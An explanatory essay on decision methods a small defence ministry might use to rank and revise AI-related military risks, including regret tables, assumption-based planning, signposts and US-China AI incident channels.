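For proxy wars, the paper rates it "likely" that improvements in AI will increase both great-power involvement and escalation, and "somewhat likely" that they will weaken de-escalation. "Somewhat likely" is not on the yardstick. It seems to mean one step below "likely", because the paper uses that pair to illustrate that its near-term ratings are generally one step lower.

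Readers could easily misuse these ratings, because they cover only the direction of a change. Kempkey and colleagues warn that "highly likely" means a factor will probably rise but does not indicate how far. For example, AI might be almost certain to raise one risk by 2 percent and unlikely, at 30 percent, to triple another of the same size. The expected increase is about 2 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second, so ranking them by the wording would put them in the wrong order.

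Nor can anyone multiply these ratings to get the chance of a war. Even where the words do describe the steps of a pathway, people tend to misjudge what a chain of them adds up to. If four steps in a row are each "likely", the chance that all four happen is between

0.55⁴ ≈ 0.09 and 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

so the whole chain is at best "unlikely".

Kempkey and colleagues rated each pathway to people losing control of advanced AI for plausibility, for severity, and for whether smaller wars add to the danger. They chose not to express the danger as a formula because they thought it would give false precision. That seems the right choice, because a formula based on four guesses looks more scientific than a paragraph containing the same guesses, and a busy official is more likely to copy the formula.

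### Five variables that several pathways share

The paper's most practical idea for setting priorities needs no probabilities. Its authors looked for causes that appear in more than one pathway and found five:

- the quality of the information available to leaders
- how little time they have to decide
- how threatening great powers think their rivals are
- how far AI capabilities spread
- how far international norms erode

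All else being equal, a cause that several pathways share deserves attention first, because one measure can weaken them all. If the ministry and its neighbour agreed to wait 24 hours before responding to any border incident, the delay would help after a false alarm, a forged video or a stray drone.

But the count depends on how the analysts drew the pathways. An analyst who splits one pathway into three counts every cause in it three times. Kempkey and colleagues also left interactions between pathways out of their model, so their ratings are too low where pathways strengthen each other and too high where one trend drives several of them. They don't estimate which error is larger.

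### Plans that do tolerably in every future

Analysts using robust decision making, a method researchers at RAND developed, start with the plans a government could adopt and look for where each would fail. They build a simple computer model and run every plan through thousands of combinations of assumptions. Six uncertain quantities with ten possible values each give a million combinations. The analysts then use a program to look for what the failures have in common.

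The ministry might find that hiding launchers among decoys fails mainly when the neighbour's software recognises more than 70 percent of the decoys and the neighbour's missiles arrive within 20 minutes. The experts then have to judge whether that combination is plausible by 2035, which they know more about than the chance of nuclear war they would otherwise have to estimate.

If a plan fails in 5 percent of the million futures, reporting a 5 percent chance of failure treats all the futures as equally likely. Users of the method sometimes overlook that this is itself a probability estimate, and probably a bad one. The computer also can't test a future that nobody put into the model.

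Assumption-based planning, also from RAND, needs no computer. Planners take an existing plan and write down what it assumes. They pick out the assumptions that could plausibly fail while the plan is in use and whose failure would force them to change it. For each one, they choose a signpost, an event that would show the assumption was starting to fail. They also choose one action to help keep the assumption true and another in case it fails.

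| The ministry assumes that | Signpost | To keep it true | In case it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The neighbour can't tell decoys from launchers | In an exercise, its troops ignore the decoys | Change the decoys every year | Move the launchers more often |
| An officer checks each report against the photograph | A new manual drops the check | Propose that both countries require it | Agree on a way to call the neighbour quickly |
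| The neighbour can't read the ministry's orders | The neighbour suddenly replaces its own encryption | Limit what goes out by radio | Practise switching to another algorithm |

This is probably the best starting point for a small ministry, since a few people can do it in a week. The team has to notice its own assumptions, though, and the most dangerous are often the ones nobody thinks to write down. An outsider, or an officer who dislikes the plan, may find more of them than the people who wrote it.

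### One table and three winning plans

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best plan for that future.

Suppose the ministry has three plans, and the neighbour's military AI could make slow progress, uneven progress or a breakthrough. The costs are invented and cover spending and damage.

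| Plan | Slow | Uneven | Breakthrough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy defences | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Hotline and hedges | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 |

The smallest loss under any plan is 0 if progress is slow, 25 if it is uneven and 40 if there is a breakthrough. Subtracting each of these minimums from every loss in its column gives the regrets.

| Plan | Slow | Uneven | Breakthrough | Largest regret |
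| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy defences | 30 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Hotline and hedges | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 15 | 60 | 60 |

The hotline and hedges win. Now suppose the ministry's experts do give probabilities: 90 percent for slow progress, 8 percent for uneven progress and 2 percent for a breakthrough. The expected costs are

heavy defences: 0.9 × 30 + 0.08 × 30 + 0.02 × 40 = 30.2

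hotline and hedges: 0.9 × 10 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.02 × 60 = 12.2

wait: 0.9 × 0 + 0.08 × 40 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.2

and waiting wins easily. A minister who cares only about the worst that can happen would compare the highest cost of each plan (40, 60 and 100) and choose heavy defences. Each of the three plans is the best under one of the three rules.

The expected-cost answer depends on having probabilities good enough to act on. It also treats a loss of 100 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10, although a country may be able to recover from ten small losses and not from one large one. The regret answer depends on the ministry having listed the right futures, and it ignores how likely they are, so a breakthrough gets the same weight whether its probability is one in a million or one in two.

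A stranger weakness of ranking plans by regret is that adding a plan nobody wants can change which one wins. Suppose an arms company proposes a crash programme that costs 90 if progress is slow or uneven but only 10 if there is a breakthrough. The lowest cost under a breakthrough falls from 40 to 10. The hotline plan's largest regret rises to 50, while that of heavy defences stays at 30 and that of the crash programme is 90. Heavy defences now win because their largest regret is the smallest of the three, even though the only change was to add a programme that the ministry rejects.

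All three rules assume that the costs are right. If waiting during a breakthrough would cost more than 450 instead of 100, the hotline plan would have a lower expected cost than waiting, even with a 2 percent chance of a breakthrough. For a risk that includes nuclear war, 450 may be far too low.

The ministry can also use the table to find which probabilities would change its decision. With the chance of uneven progress held at 8 percent, waiting has the lowest expected cost as long as the chance of a breakthrough is below 16 percent. The hotline and hedges are best between 16 and 47 percent, and heavy defences are best above that. Experts don't need to choose between 1 and 5 percent, because both lead to waiting. If some say 5 percent and others say 30, their disagreement affects the decision and is worth spending money to resolve. Black and colleagues, who declined to give likelihoods for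 their ten issues, could have asked their interviewees whether a likelihood was above or below a threshold like these.

### The case for planning for the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that events usually determine a government's priorities. The attacks of September 2001 overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a predictable relationship with Moscow. They write that policymakers could foresee many of the underlying trends in each case but mostly failed to plan for the hardest form those trends might take. They expect AI to be even more disruptive. They therefore argue that leaders should prepare for it even if they doubt the boldest forecasts, and that some steps that seem unnecessary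 today will look obvious in hindsight.

The three examples show that improvising has serious consequences for governments. But Chorev and Predd picked them because the worst had happened. To judge whether planning for the worst is a good habit, we would also need to count the feared events that never happened and what governments spent preparing for them. Their argument is strongest for plans that cost little until somebody needs them, such as a rehearsed procedure for the first day after a breakthrough, and gives much less support to buying heavy defences now.

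Critics object that worst-case lists can help bring about the dangers they describe. If the ministry publishes an estimate that the neighbour could find every launcher by 2030, the neighbour's generals have a new argument for buying the program. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes this as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, in which countries rush out poorly tested systems because they fear that others will deploy first. It cites poison gas, which competition may have brought into use sooner in the First World War, and the jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters that Germany funded in the Second, although none matured until after the war.

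In 2021 CNAS considered talk of an AI arms race overblown because military spending on AI was still modest. It worried more about a race to cut corners on safety. Kempkey and colleagues cite research linking arms races between existing rivals to a markedly higher chance of war. They add that arms races don't reliably cause war and that countries may simply be modernising at the same time.

The objection applies to some responses much more than others. Long-range missiles bought to destroy the neighbour's command posts would frighten it whatever the ministry's reasons, while decoys, more frequent moves and a hotline threaten nobody. The cost table leaves out this difference because it is built on the assumption that the ministry's actions don't affect the neighbour's progress. If heavy defences made the neighbour speed up its own programme, their cost would be higher than 30 even in the slow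 future. The ministry can keep a worst case on its list and still avoid the responses that make it more likely.

### Signposts, dates and deletions

Analysts can revise a list honestly only if they decided beforehand what would change their minds. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the neighbour's missile force relies on the launcher-finding program. It chooses the renewal of the software contract as a signpost. It would expect to see a renewal 80 percent of the time if the missile force relied on the program and 20 percent of the time if it didn't. If a renewal appears, the chance rises to

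(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

or 31 percent. If the contract lapses, the chance falls to about 3 percent. Ministries tend to record the first kind of news and forget the second.

Secrecy weakens the second kind. If the missile force would hide most renewals, and the ministry would see one only 40 percent of the time, seeing none lowers the chance only from 10 to about 8 percent. Failing to see a signpost that a rival can easily hide is therefore a poor reason to take a risk off the list.

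Analysts can also use signposts to test broader assumptions. Horowitz writes that the danger AI poses to nuclear stability depends partly on how prone complex systems are to accidents. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in complex systems with tightly connected parts. People who think luck prevented an accidental nuclear war in the past should worry about adding any AI to nuclear systems, while those who credit planning and training can worry less. Near misses in the ministry's own command posts would be some evidence about which group is right, if officers reported them honestly.

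An entry on the list needs a date, because a reader can't otherwise tell whether "unlikely" was written last month or before the neighbour's latest purchase. It should also give the probability separately from the analysts' confidence in it. They can be very confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and have almost no confidence in the same figure for a general's intentions. A full entry might read:

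*5 December 2026. It is unlikely (25–35 percent) that the neighbour's missile force will use the program for targeting before 2028. Confidence is low and rests on two tenders and one interview. Review in June 2027, or at once if the program appears in an exercise.*

Kempkey and colleagues also state a condition for their ratings, all of which assume that smaller states and armed groups will get hold of capable AI. If this happens more slowly than expected, the effects will be later or weaker. The weapons team in Yemen that used Claude is some evidence for this assumption, but not for their more specific idea that groups pass such capabilities to each other through war zones, because the team used a commercial product.

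Deleting an entry is harder than adding one, more because of officials' careers than because of the evidence. An official who removes a risk that later occurs will have to explain the decision to an inquiry, but will face no questions for leaving an obsolete entry in place for ten years. Stokes's list grew from five entries in the CNAS study to six in the version presented to Congress.

One remedy is to give every entry an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody renews it with new evidence. Another is to move old entries to an archive, recording why they were removed and which signpost would bring them back. Officials can approve this more comfortably than a deletion. Very severe risks need a stricter rule for removal, because the absence of bad news is weak evidence against them. The ministry might drop an entry on faulty maintenance software after two quiet years but keep one on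 false missile warnings for as long as the neighbour has missiles.

### Deciding what to find out

A list also tells intelligence agencies what to look for. The cost table gives a rough idea of what an answer is worth. With the experts' probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent, the best plan is to wait, at an expected cost of 5.2. If a perfect spy could tell the ministry which future was coming, it would choose the best plan every time, at an expected cost of

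0.9 × 0 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.02 × 40 = 2.8

The spy is therefore worth at most 2.4. If the probabilities were 50, 30 and 20 percent, the limit would be 9. Information is worth most when the ministry is close to changing its plan.

By this standard, some interesting questions are not worth much money. The ministry might want to know which model the neighbour's program runs on, but the answer wouldn't affect its decision if it would scatter its launchers either way. The first question should be whether an officer sees the photograph or only a red dot, because the answer could determine whether the ministry asks for a hotline. Analysts can look for other useful questions among the shared variables, since an answer about decision time, for example, affects several entries at once.

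### Confidence-building measures

Lists of risks are also useful in diplomacy. Puscas first developed categories of risk, then asked governments which confidence-building measures they might accept. CNAS divides such measures into four groups: sharing information, allowing inspectors or observers, setting rules for how forces behave when they meet, and limiting how ready forces are to fight.

The idea grew out of the Cold War. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. Talks that began in 1967 led to their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by warships and provided for regular consultation.

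Later agreements have had mixed results. Border agreements between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but both sides mostly kept to their earlier agreement not to use firearms, which probably saved lives. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued.

The CNAS paper, by Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an earlier version of the autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz recommended again in 2026. States would share information, agree on how their drones and uncrewed vessels behave when they meet, and consult after an incident, possibly over a hotline. A rival can check whether a drone follows rules about visible behaviour, such as keeping its distance. Most other arms control for AI is hard to verify because outsiders can't see how the software works.

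The best rules are those that nobody gains by breaking. If both countries announced and followed a rule that their drones would fire only after being fired on, neither side's drones would start a fight. CNAS also gives an example of rules that collapsed. Before the First World War, the laws of naval warfare required warships to follow certain procedures when they stopped merchant ships. Submarines that surfaced to comply were in danger, and the incentive to ignore the rules was too strong. Countries would have a similar incentive to break an agreement on drones once obeying it meant losing them.

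Sharing advice on testing is a harder choice because it could prevent accidents but would also help the neighbour build AI that works better in war. The ministry would have to decide whether it prefers the neighbour to have a reliable launcher-finder or one that makes mistakes. There may be no good answer when a program mostly affects the ministry's ability to retaliate, but a reliable missile-warning program is clearly safer for both countries than an unreliable one.

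Horowitz reports that sixty countries had endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI by 2026. But the states that most need limits on automatic launch may be the least willing to accept them, because they fear a first strike could kill their leaders.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In 2026 the United States and China began to build something of this kind. After a summit in Beijing in May, China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Washington had issued no similar statement at the time of writing. The two governments' accounts became more similar after Xi Jinping visited the United States in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists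 an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. It also records the two militaries' agreement to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The White House described the same dialogue and channel but used Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds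 Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Risk lists could help the negotiators fill those gaps, because a threshold for an alert is an entry on a list with a number attached. A duty officer can quickly tell whether "a drone has crossed the border and its operator has lost contact for ten minutes", but "a serious incident" is too vague to recognise. The two sides would also have to agree on which channel to use for such a drone. Bessent described the AI channel as a way to warn of serious incidents involving a country's models, while the planned memorandum covers military crises. A military drone run by a faulty model could fall under both, and each office might assume that the other was giving the warning.

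The next summit, in Shenzhen in November, produced a broader promise. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports Bessent's statement that the leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. Biden and Xi's 2024 promise covered only nuclear weapons. The new one covers far more but is harder to check, because an officer who approves a target after a glance at the screen is also involved in the decision.

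A channel between rivals is more useful when it carries messages that an innocent country is much more likely to send than one planning an attack. Suppose the neighbour's software reports that the ministry's launchers are moving, and the neighbour's leaders think there is a 10 percent chance of an attack. The ministry telephones to say that it is an exercise. An innocent ministry would always say so, but one planning an attack would say the same perhaps 90 percent of the time, so the call lowers the chance only to about 9 percent. Now suppose the ministry also offers to park the launchers in the open for the next satellite to photograph, and does so. If an innocent ministry could do this 90 percent of the time and one preparing to attack only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 1 percent. The two countries would have to agree on such gestures in advance, because they would have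 no time to invent them during a crisis.

The ministry could add an entry for any channel of its own, with a date and a signpost. If the two duty officers have not completed a test call within six months, the ministry should plan as though the channel did not exist.
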